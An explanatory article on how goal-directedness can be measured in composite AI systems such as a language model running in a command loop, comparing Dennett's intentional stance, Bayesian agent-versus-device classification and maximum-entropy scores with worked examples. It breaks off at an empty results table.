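# Goal-directedness of composite AI systems compared with their components

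## What it means to compare a system's goals with those of its parts

Goal-directedness is how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues some goal. A cat stalking a bird has a lot of it, and a falling stone has almost none. Many AI systems consist of several parts, which may be more or less goal-directed than the whole.

A user might ask a program to sort the photographs on her laptop into folders by year. The program passes her request to a language model, a system that takes in text and produces text, and the model replies with a command for the computer. A short loop of ordinary code runs the command, copies the computer's output into the model's next input, and calls the model again. When a folder name is already in use, the loop passes the error message to the model, which writes a new command that works around the problem. After forty rounds, the photographs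 are in their folders.

It is unclear which of the three pursued the goal. The user wanted the result, but she had left to make tea and could not have written the commands. We can suppose that the model only answers questions about computers, and would have explained how to delete the photographs if asked that instead. The loop runs whatever text it receives. Yet something kept working at a task and got around obstacles, which is roughly what people mean by pursuing a goal.

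The user, the model and the loop form a *composite*, a system of two or more components that exchange inputs and outputs. A *component* is a part that can be described by its own inputs and outputs. The model, for example, takes in text and produces text. The *system boundary* is the choice of what counts as the system and what counts as its environment. The user's wish is inside the system if the boundary includes all three components, but it is an input if the boundary includes only the model and the loop. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software that surrounds a model, storing memory, calling tools and feeding outputs back as inputs. In this example, the scaffold consists only of the loop.

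Goal-directedness is only one aspect of agency. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook distinguishes eight, including autonomy, embodiment and learning. He rates a video recommendation system high on goal-directedness but very low on embodiment and on reflection about its own goals. Saying that the photo sorter pursues a goal therefore doesn't imply that it is conscious, or an agent in any fuller sense.

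### Goals as whatever predicts behaviour

The best-known account of when to ascribe a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can reason from its material state and the laws of nature (the physical stance), assume that it will function as its designer intended (the design stance), or ascribe information and goals to it and work out the most reasonable thing for it to do (the *intentional stance*). His example was a chess computer, because the best ones in 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent's best way to predict a move was to work out the strongest one. Dennett set aside whether the machine "really" has desires, because what one calls them doesn't change the calculation.

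A decade later, Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably, over a wide range, has beliefs and desires in the full sense. The method is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Applied to the photo sorter, the method predicts, without any inspection of the model's weights, that if the disk fills up halfway through the job, the next commands will free some space or switch to another drive.

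One worry is that this method can ascribe a goal to anything. Dennett noted that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answered that this description doesn't help us predict anything, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Ascribing a goal has to improve on some plainer description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses as its plainer description the system's input-output rule, and calls a system described this way a *device*. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The paper's third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program.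 The network plays well even without searching through future moves, and "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

The last example shows that a goal can be the best predictor of a component's behaviour even when the component only reacts to its input, as the policy network does to board positions. So we can't conclude that the model in the photo case lacks a goal just because it only reacts to text.

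Another objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, imagines Martians who can predict every human movement particle by particle. They don't need the intentional stance, which seems to imply that, from their point of view, people have no beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Countless different finger motions and vocal sounds can place the same order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds to all of them alike. Composite systems have such patterns too. If a different company's model is put into the loop, the commands may differ line by line while the photographs end up in the same folders.

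Dennett also used a thermostat as an example. If you take out its control mechanism and connect it to other inputs and outputs, it will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so what its "goal" is about depends on the wiring. But suppose the device can also see when occupants are shivering, stores some facts about geography, and buys its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do as it stands. So the more elaborate a component is, the less its goal depends on the composite around it.

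Language models do not fit neatly on this scale. They are very complex inside, yet the same model can sort photographs in one scaffold and answer customer complaints in another. Dennett's account can partly accommodate this, since he expected a rich system to register a change in its surroundings and move into a state that suits the new surroundings. But then the goal depends on that state and those surroundings, so examining the component alone will not reveal it.

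### Goals as inner causes

The main rival to Dennett's view holds that a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. Dennett compared this to having a virus, which is a fact about the inside of the body that outside observers can guess at more or less accurately. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the standard theory of agency defines agency as the capacity for action that can be explained by mental states such as goals. Philosophers disagree about what these states are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that to have an intention is to have a suitable desire and belief, whereas many philosophers of action now think that intentions are separate states that play a distinct role in planning and guiding action.

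Cognitive scientists can test for such states. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with new knowledge about the world. Suppose a rat has learned where the water is in a maze, and an experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old place after minimal training, researchers count that as evidence of a goal, whereas a rat that keeps running there has a habit. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) applies a similar approach to language models, examining their internal representations and their dispositions to act.

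One could run the same sort of test on the photo sorter by changing the request midway from folders by year to folders by place. If the commands change accordingly, some stored state is controlling them. In a simple scaffold, that state is probably a line of text in the memory file, which puts the goal in the only component that does no thinking. This is odd but perhaps not a fatal problem, since the text has no effect until a model reads it.

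The two views can disagree about composites that behave alike but differ inside. Suppose one composite stores its goal in a file, while the other sorts out of a habit fixed by training. If they behave the same in every situation, the intentional stance gives no reason to judge them differently. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that one can predict from this stance, "whatever its innards". An inner-cause theorist may still judge the two differently. Dennett thought people failed to separate two empirical claims, that there is a real pattern in behaviour and that a matching pattern inside produces it. He considered the first beyond serious doubt, and some version of the second probably right but unproven.

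The behavioural view has a practical advantage for composite systems, because the messages between components are usually recorded, while a user's thoughts are not. But a habit and a goal look the same over a narrow range of situations, so an observer needs to vary the situation before ascribing a goal.

### Whether the choice of boundary makes goals subjective

Orseau and colleagues start by assuming a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, but with a composite, what counts as the system is in dispute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the boundary between nearly any agent and its environment can plausibly be drawn in many ways, and that we can't judge whether a system is an agent until we choose one. It describes this as one of four such choices and calls all four arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting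 Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes studying how each component works alone and with the others, and attributing genuine agency only to systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing.

The objection seems to rest on a confusion between "relative" and "subjective". Velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but within a given frame it can be measured objectively. Dennett made much the same point about the intentional stance. Anyone is free to adopt it or not, but how well it then predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. Similarly, once someone has specified which components a system includes, whether a goal predicts its behaviour is a factual question. Because the answer can depend on which components are included, asking whether a system has a goal is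 incomplete until its boundary is explicit.

Even "the model" is ambiguous, because the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, some of them directed at opposite goals. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. If he is right, the photo sorter's model component is the entity tied to its own conversation, and the user who wants her photographs deleted is talking to a different one.

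### Five terms and a mouse

Three formal measures turn these ideas into numbers or tests: a Bayesian classification of systems as agents or devices, a maximum-entropy score, and a search for agents in causal graphs. A small example from MacDermott and colleagues illustrates all the terms these measures rely on. A mouse stands in the middle of a row of cells, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

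A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. This mouse's policy is to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on.

A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes, used here to state a hypothesis about a goal. Suppose we assign +1 to cheese and −1 to no cheese. The mouse's expected utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, compared with 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 1 for one that never errs. The assigned values are part of the hypothesis and don't have to be represented inside the mouse.

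*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a choice is. For options with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p ln p, measured in nats. A fair coin flip has 0.693 nats. The mouse has −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500, and a mouse that never errs has zero. The figures for the mice are calculated given what the mouse observes. Someone who could not see the cheese would see the perfect mouse go left half the time and right half the time, and would calculate its entropy as 0.693. The same mistake is easy to make with a composite, where a component's replies can look random to anyone who has not read the messages it is replying to.

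A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Here the side of the cheese (S) affects the mouse's move (D), and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). The arrows support predictions about interventions as well as observations. In trials where the mouse goes left on its own, it gets the cheese 80% of the time. If the experimenter places it on the left in every trial, this drops to 50%, because the intervention removes the arrow from S to D.

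A *decision variable* is a variable in the graph that the analyst treats as a choice. When the analyst marks D as the decision, the mouse stays the same, but the graph no longer fixes the probability of each move. The analyst can then compare the mouse's actual policy with others it might have had. In a graph of the photo sorter, the boundary goes around the model if the analyst marks only the model's commands as decisions, and expands to include the user if the analyst also marks her request.

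### Four combinations of part and whole

With the boundary and the components fixed, a composite falls into one of four cases.

| | The whole is goal-directed | The whole is not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one part is goal-directed** | A rowing crew: the rowers try to win, and their boat makes for the finish line | A traffic jam: every driver is heading home, and the jam is not heading anywhere |
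| **No part is goal-directed** | A chess program: each instruction moves or compares numbers, and the program plays to win | A rockslide: the stones fall, and so does the heap |

How the photo sorter is classified depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the boundary includes the user, the sorter belongs with the rowing crew. If it excludes her, and neither the model nor the loop scores as goal-directed alone, the sorter belongs with the chess program, even though its hardware and code are the same.

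The top right-hand case can arise even when the parts seem to agree. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with a large cheese ahead and a small cheese on each side of the way. Two sensible paths each collect a small cheese, on opposite sides, and then the large one. The average of these paths runs straight ahead to the large cheese and misses both small ones. That is a poor path for the combined goal of getting all three cheeses but a perfectly good one for the goal of reaching the large cheese, so a conclusion that the whole is undirected holds only for the goals that have been tested.

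The bottom left-hand case can arise because what an effective agent needs may be spread across a composite's components. Such an agent needs at least goals, the planning capacity to choose actions that further them, situational awareness of the circumstances that matter to them, and the implementation capacity to act. These are hard to separate in a person, but different parts of a composite may supply them. A patient supplies the goal of getting well and swallows the pills, while the doctor supplies the diagnosis and the plan. In the photo sorter, the user supplies the goal, the model supplies the plan, and the scaffold supplies the power to act. Awareness is split because the model has general knowledge of computers and the scaffold reports what is on this one. Some planners may have no goals of their own, and a text file can contain a goal without being able to plan.

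## Classifying a system as an agent or a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison of descriptions into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then calculates how probable the outputs would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent. An agent here is a system that chooses its outputs to maximise some utility function, perhaps with mistakes. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that this probability is subjective, because it depends on the observer's prior assumptions. Dennett likewise held that a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

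### From behaviour to a probability

The observer doesn't know which device or which agent she might be watching, so each side of the comparison is a *mixture*, a weighted average of many specific hypotheses. She sets the weights, called her *prior*, before seeing any behaviour.

A device is a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each context. The device mixture averages over all values these probabilities could have, treating them as equally likely at the start. In effect, it predicts that the system will do what it has done most often in the same context. If there are A possible moves and the system has made a certain move n times in N visits to a context, the predicted probability of that move next time is (n + 1)/(N + A). With two possible moves, the mixture gives a sequence of four lefts in the same context a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5. It learns about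 each context separately and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

The agent mixture uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which reasons backwards from behaviour to the goal that would make sense of it. For each candidate utility function, the observer works out the best moves at every step, given the environment. She assumes that the agent picks one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, where ε is its error rate. Since she doesn't know the error rate, she averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose that there are only two moves, that one of them is better at each of T steps, and that the system picks the better one k times. The average is then

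1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. With more than two moves, one also divides by the number of best moves at each step where the system chose one of them, and by the number of other moves at each step where it didn't. The agent mixture is the weighted average of these results over all candidate goals.

The error rate allows an imperfect agent to count as an agent, but a single rate is accurate only if mistakes are equally likely in every situation. A novice chess player makes most of her mistakes in complicated positions, so a single rate describes her play badly.

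Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of 1/2, which then cancel out:

P(agent) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that the mixtures assign to the observed outputs. Two equally good explanations give 0.5.

### Paths through a small maze

The paper tests the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. As a device, the triangle reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 combinations of these, so even without random errors there are 4²⁴ possible devices, or about 280 trillion. As an agent, the triangle has one of only four possible goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

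For each description, the table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigns to the path. Lower values are better, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in favor of the better description by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
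| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Along the walls, turning when one is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

Most of these classifications are as one would hope, but the second and third rows show that P(agent) does not measure how well a system pursues its goal. The direct path favours an agent by 6.85 nats (odds of about 940 to 1), and the clumsy path by 11.49 nats (about 98,000 to 1). The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed on the clumsy path, but that path provides more evidence for an agent because it is longer and harder to reproduce by reacting to the next cell.

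The wall-follower is harder to classify than its large gap suggests, because one might naturally say that it wants to avoid walls. This goal was not among the four candidates, but it probably wouldn't have won anyway. Nearly every move in an open space avoids the walls, so the goal does little to predict the next move, while the rule "Turn right when there is a wall in front" specifies it exactly.

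In the fifth row, the triangle stops pursuing one balloon before reaching it. With a single fixed goal, the agent cost would be 92.14, and the device description would have a much lower cost. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change its goal, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. To make this work, they replace the average over all error rates with an average over 50 fixed ones. Allowing goal changes adds at most ln(t + 1) to the cost for an agent that never changes its goal, which is 4.6 nats after 99 steps. This is a small increase for being able to explain goal changes, although an observer who allows too many of them could explain almost any behavior this way.

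The random path gets a 0.92 probability of being a device. But a rule that gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 has a negative log-likelihood of only 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, lower than that of either mixture. The device mixture therefore fits the path better than the agent mixture does, but both fit it poorly, and an observer could not tell this from the final probability alone.

The experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves, so any goal behind its straight run to the magenta balloon was presumably the experimenter's. The calculation applies to the triangle because the boundary was drawn around it, but it does not show who chose the moves.

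### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

The formulas also help with the three informal examples that Orseau and colleagues take from Dennett. One is a falling stone, which Newton's laws describe better than any goal does. The stone has no obvious outputs, so an observer has to treat its position at each moment as an output.

Suppose an observer sees the thermostat heat on four cold readings and stay off on four warm ones. The device mixture assigns probability 1/5 to the behavior on each kind of reading, or 1/25 in all. Suppose there are also three candidate goals: to stay near the setting, to make the room as hot as possible, and to make it as cold as possible. The first fits all eight readings and gives the observed behavior probability 1/9. The other two each fit four, so they each give it probability 1/(9 × 70) = 1/630. The average over the three goals is 4/105, and P(agent) is 0.49,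 so the classification is borderline.

A broken thermostat that heats on all eight readings gets 0.65. Two of the three goals now fit well: wanting a hot room, and wanting a cold room but making a mistake every time. It seems wrong that breaking a thermostat should make it more of an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a similar point about a thermostat stuck at 20°, which one can describe as wanting exactly 20°, and argues that some further principle is needed to determine which goals are meaningful. This calculation relies on the list of three candidate goals for that, which works rather badly.

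*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two versions of AlphaGo's policy network. The researchers trained the first on 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves, which it did correctly 57% of the time. They trained the second further by having it play against earlier versions of itself and rewarding wins. Without searching ahead, the second network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

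"It wants to win at Go" is a short description of either network, even though the first only learned to imitate people who wanted to win. But nobody can calculate the best move, because Go has about 250 legal moves per position and games last about 150 moves. An observer would have to use a strong program's choice instead, and the network's score would then depend on how good that program was.

AlphaGo combines a policy network, a second network that estimates who will win, and a search procedure. Silver and colleagues found that the policy network trained to win was the stronger player by itself, but AlphaGo played better with the one trained to imitate people. They suggest that this is because people consider a more varied range of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore.

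### The same planner inside and outside the boundary

Orseau and colleagues assume, to simplify matters, that the system is clearly identified, and much of the difficulty with composites lies in this assumption. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) makes the same assumption by defining an agent as a "distinguished entity" within a larger system, which someone must first distinguish. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* points out that for a learning program built on a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The best policy can differ between the two.

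Moving the system's boundary changes every part of the calculation. If the system includes both a user and a planner, the user's request is an internal message and the environment is whatever the planner acts on. If the system is only the planner, the request is an input and the user is part of the environment, so the observer may need to predict the user's next request to work out the planner's best actions. The set of possible goals also changes, because in this framework a utility function can depend only on the system's own inputs and outputs. The planner can therefore have the goal of following requests only if the observer counts them as inputs.

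For example, suppose a planner steers a cart left or right in eight trials. Each trial has a blue target on one side and a red one on the other, and blue is on each side four times. A device's context is which side blue is on. The candidate goals are reaching blue and reaching red, weighted equally.

First, put the boundary around the planner and a user who always asks for blue. This composite reaches blue in all eight trials. In each context, it makes the same move four times out of four, so M_device = 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. The goal of reaching blue fits all eight moves, so it gets 1/9. The goal of reaching red fits none of them, but C(8, 0) is also 1, so it gets 1/9 too. The average is 1/9, and

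P(agent) = (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/25) = 25/34 ≈ 0.74.

The agent hypothesis scores higher because it has one unknown error rate, estimated from all eight trials, while the device hypothesis requires a separate estimate for each side from only four. But the calculation doesn't identify the composite's goal, because reaching blue every time counts equally as evidence of aiming for blue and of aiming for red and always failing. A simple fix is to limit error rates to at most 1/2. The agent hypothesis then has the same average likelihood, exactly 1/9, but blue accounts for 511/512 of it.

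If blue had been on the left in all eight trials, there would have been a single context. Both mixtures would have given 1/9, so P(agent) would have been 0.5. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this as a general problem in *Discovering Agents*. When a system makes only a simple choice between two options, its policy already has a very short description, which a goal can't make shorter. They also object that the method can mistake a system that is optimal by accident for an agent. More varied trials help with the first problem, but slowly. After 80 evenly split trials, the composite that always reaches blue gets a P(agent) of 0.95.

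The observer can also draw the boundary around the planner alone, which serves other users as well. Half of the requests are for blue and half for red, evenly spread over the two sides, and the planner fulfils them all. The observer cannot see the requests. In each context, she sees two moves to the left and two to the right, so M_device = (1/30)² = 1/900. Each goal fits four of the eight moves, so M_agent = 1/630. P(agent) is therefore (1/630)/(1/630 + 1/900), or about 0.59. However, a fair coin would give this sequence of moves a probability of 1/256, more than twice what either hypothesis gives. The planner looks slightly more like an agent than a device only because both hypotheses predict its moves badly.

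The two calculations concern different inputs and different behaviour, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.74 does not mean that adding a user made the planner more goal-directed. P(agent) also depends on the order of the requests. It rises to nearly 0.9 if the four requests for blue all come before the four for red and the observer allows for changes of goal. The planner then looks like an agent whose goal changed from blue to red, although only the requests changed.

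Letting the observer see the requests creates four contexts, one for each combination of side and request. The planner visits each context twice and makes the same move both times. M_device is now (1/3)⁴ = 1/81. If the only candidate goals are still blue and red, M_agent remains 1/630, and P(agent) falls to 0.11. Suppose she then adds "do as told" as a third goal. It fits all eight moves and gets 1/9, the average over the three goals is 4/105, and

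P(agent) = (4/105) / (4/105 + 1/81) ≈ 0.76.

So the probability that the planner is an agent is 0.59, 0.11 or 0.76, although it makes the same eight moves for the same reasons each time. The posterior compares only the hypotheses the observer has allowed, given the inputs she has recorded, so it isn't a property of the planner alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments is that a goal can always be described more finely. For example, a tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by some margin. Similarly, if a planner has only ever received requests for blue, the goals "reach blue" and "do as told" fit its behaviour equally well.

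But the observer can ask for red and see what happens. If the planner goes to red, she has learned something about it that doesn't depend on how she prefers to describe it. This supports a more limited conclusion than theirs: a posterior is relative to a list of hypotheses, but experiments can decide between the hypotheses on the list. Experiments can't identify a goal that nobody listed, and there is no agreed way to draw up the list. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as work mathematicians have yet to do.

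### When a device can contain an agent

One way to avoid choosing a list of hypotheses might be to allow every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this with Solomonoff's prior, which gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Short programs get most of the weight, and if some program describes the system correctly, the weighted mixture of programs will eventually predict almost as well as that program.

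The difficulty is that one of these programs is a general planner. Suppose it takes c bits to write a program that accepts any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Every agent can then also be described as a device by attaching its goal to this program, which adds c bits to the description. The device mixture can therefore never fall below the agent mixture by more than a factor of 2ᶜ. If c were 10, the odds in favour of an agent could never exceed 1,024 to 1, no matter how long the observer watched. A real planner would need many more bits, so the observer might never reach the limit. Still, the shortest device description of a good Go player might be a program that tries to win at Go, and it is odd to count that program's success as evidence against agency.

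This matters for composites such as the photo sorter, which is a short loop of ordinary code with a planner inside it. Calling it a device that contains a planner describes how its makers built it.

The paper's remedy is the speed prior, which also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so a device can no longer imitate an agent without a large penalty. But the agent hypotheses aren't penalised for planning time, so if any device can be represented as an agent, everything may start to look like an agent instead. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, so that a goal that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a trillion rather than one in a million. They offer the factor of two only as an example and don't derive it. The larger penalty would also count against classifying a system as an agent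 when its goal really was complicated.

Trivial goals are another difficulty for a prior that admits every utility function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites a classic result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. An agent with this goal has no preferences, so it would presumably choose its moves at random. Suppose we add this goal to the four balloon goals, with equal weights, and return to the triangle that moved at random for 100 steps. The negative log-likelihood of its moves under the agent hypothesis drops to about 140.2, below the device's 141.64, and its probability of being an agent rises from 0.08 to about 0.8. Adding a random device to the device hypotheses would undo this, so the result depends on whether the observer includes random behaviour among the agents, the devices or both.

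Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid trivial goals of this sort by drawing rewards at random between −1 and 1, so the rewards are almost never zero everywhere. Their score is the probability of getting a policy by choosing random rewards and then acting optimally for them, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. With equal priors, this score equals the posterior odds, so a probability of 0.74 corresponds to a score of about 2.8. In another version, most situations have no reward, which favours policies that look far ahead.

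There are too many reward functions to go through one by one, so Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the score. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and kept more options open. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one random token per sequence. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the two groups apart, even when the copies had learned from a different set of problems.

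This shows that the way a model was trained leaves traces inside it. It is less clear that the traces relate to goals, since feedback on a single token is only loosely analogous to a distant reward. The classifier would also cover only part of a composite system. In the photo sorter, it could be applied to the model but not to the text file that holds the user's request, which has no activations.

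## Scoring goal-directedness by maximum entropy

The estimated probability that a system is an agent depends on how long someone has watched it. The composite that always reached the blue target got 0.74 after eight trials and 0.95 after eighty, although it had not become any better at reaching blue. MacDermott and colleagues proposed *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how closely behaviour follows a goal and doesn't rise just because the record gets longer. MEG is the number of nats by which a supposed goal predicts a system's choices better than random guessing does.

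MEG also drops the device hypothesis and compares the goal hypothesis only with chance. A thermostat that always responds correctly therefore gets the highest possible score, whereas the Bayesian comparison rated it borderline.

### From a goal to a prediction

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goal alone means predicting perfect behaviour, but real systems make mistakes. MEG therefore needs a prediction for every level of success. Suppose the analyst again gives the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse's expected utility can be anything from −1 to 1, depending on its policy. These values are the *attainable* expected utilities.

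Many policies earn a utility of 0.6. The mouse could go towards the cheese 80% of the time whichever side it is on, or it could go towards it every time when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The even policy has an entropy of 0.500 nats and the uneven one has 0.337. Of all the policies that earn a given utility, MEG uses the one with the highest entropy, which here is the even one. Any other choice would assume something about the mouse beyond its goal and its success rate. Doing this for every attainable utility gives the set of maximum-entropy policies, which runs from always avoiding the cheese, through random movement, to always reaching it.

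The score is then the largest value, over the policies in this set, of

E [ Σ ( ln p(d) − ln(1/A) ) ],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the option it takes, p(d) is the probability that the policy from the set gave to that option, and A is the number of options. The expectation is over what the system actually does.

For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, the best predictor in the set is the 80% policy. Its average log probability is −0.500, the negative of its entropy. A coin flip gets −0.693, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.193. A mouse that never errs gets 0 − (−0.693) = 0.693, and one that moves at random gets 0. MEG also measures the average evidence per move. Each move of the 80% mouse multiplies the odds that it pursues the cheese this well, rather than moving at random, by about 1.2 on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 24 moves.

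When there is only one decision, a maximum-entropy policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β is called the rationality parameter. The 80% policy has β = ln 2. Random movement has β = 0, perfect pursuit has an infinite β, and avoidance has a negative β.

MacDermott and colleagues extend this to *Markov decision processes*, tasks with several steps in which what happens next depends only on the current state and move. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. It values each final move by its expected utility, and each earlier move by its immediate utility plus a soft maximum of the values available afterwards, (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × value). It then compares the resulting policy's average utility with the real system's, raising β if the real system's is higher and lowering β if it is lower. Predictive accuracy has only one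 peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one.

Under these formulas, a policy's score for a known utility function depends only on the average utility it earns, not on where it makes mistakes. The lopsided mouse also scores 0.193, even though it never misses on the left.

The two measures also treat mistakes differently. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent errs equally often everywhere, while under MEG, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This seems more realistic for a chess player, who is less likely to give away a queen than a pawn, but it still doesn't account for some positions being harder than others.

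### When nobody knows the goal

An analyst may suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. She can then calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. The class might contain every utility function that a certain neural network can represent, in which case the algorithm adjusts the network's weights together with β.

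She can also specify just a *target variable*, something the goal might be about, and consider every utility function that depends on it. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, these functions effectively reduce to three cases: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to miss it, or doesn't care.

MEG scores depend heavily on the choice of target. The broken thermostat that always heats got a 0.65 probability of being an agent, higher than the working one. Suppose half the readings are cold, and the target is whether the room ends up near the setting. The broken thermostat is right half the time and scores 0, while the working one scores 0.693. If the target is the temperature itself, the broken thermostat also scores 0.693, because it behaves exactly as a system with the goal of a hot room would. MEG doesn't determine which target is sensible, but the analyst has to state her choice.

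Some systems take their goal as an input. To give such a system full credit, the target has to include the instruction that sets the goal as well as the result. Otherwise, the system may just seem to produce different results at different times.

### Scoring one component in its surroundings

To score a single component, the analyst marks only its choices as decisions. The other components stay in the causal graph as part of the environment, with their policies fixed. Several theorems about MEG affect what this score can show.

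Multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method would fix β at 1. The perfect mouse would then get an average log probability of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so it would look more goal-directed just because the analyst had doubled the numbers. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities would make the prediction worse than a coin flip. MEG avoids this because β halves when the utilities double. The analyst can therefore express a component's utility in pounds, points or folders sorted, but she can't use MEG to measure the strength of its preferences.

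The multiplier can also be negative, so a component that reliably defeats the user's goal scores as high as one that reliably serves it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. The signed version seems more useful for components that are supposed to work together.

MEG ranges from 0 to the sum of ln A over all decisions. A system reaches the upper bound when it follows the only optimal policy (or the only worst one). A component that answers one yes-or-no question can score at most 0.693, while a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can score up to 10.8 for each token. A model may score higher than the checker that approves its output simply because it has more options. Dividing each score by its upper bound would make the scores easier to compare, but the result would no longer be an amount of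 evidence.

A component also scores 0 for anything it can't affect, so a change elsewhere in the composite can reduce its score to 0. For example, if someone disconnects the photo sorter's loop from the computer's command line, the model's score for sorted photographs drops to 0, even if the model still writes the same commands.

The last theorem applies when a system affects a final outcome only through an intermediate result, and nothing else links its decisions to that outcome. The system's score for the intermediate result is then at least as high as its score for the final one. The proof gives each intermediate result a utility equal to the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so any prediction based on the final goal can also be made from the intermediate one. MacDermott and colleagues call the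 intermediate goal a *pseudo-terminal goal*, because it looks like something the system wants for its own sake.

The theorem applies only if the intermediate target is the only link between a system's actions and the final target. The mouse gets the cheese only by going to the right place, but its score for position alone is 0 because it goes left and right equally often. The theorem doesn't apply here because the side the cheese is on affects both the mouse's move and whether that move succeeds. Similarly, a model in a pipeline may affect the result only through the messages it sends. If the user's request affects both those messages and whether the result satisfies her, the theorem applies only when the intermediate target includes the request. Where it does apply, a high score for the messages doesn't show that they are a goal in themselves.

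### A walk beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right one, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended with probability 0.3. The reward for each step is +10 in the goal region, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

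One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and used an optimal policy for each version. Each policy was scored against the true reward and, for the case where the utility is unknown, against a class of utility functions represented by a small neural network. The scores are totals over all the decisions in an episode, and the unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs.

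| Squares in the goal region | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
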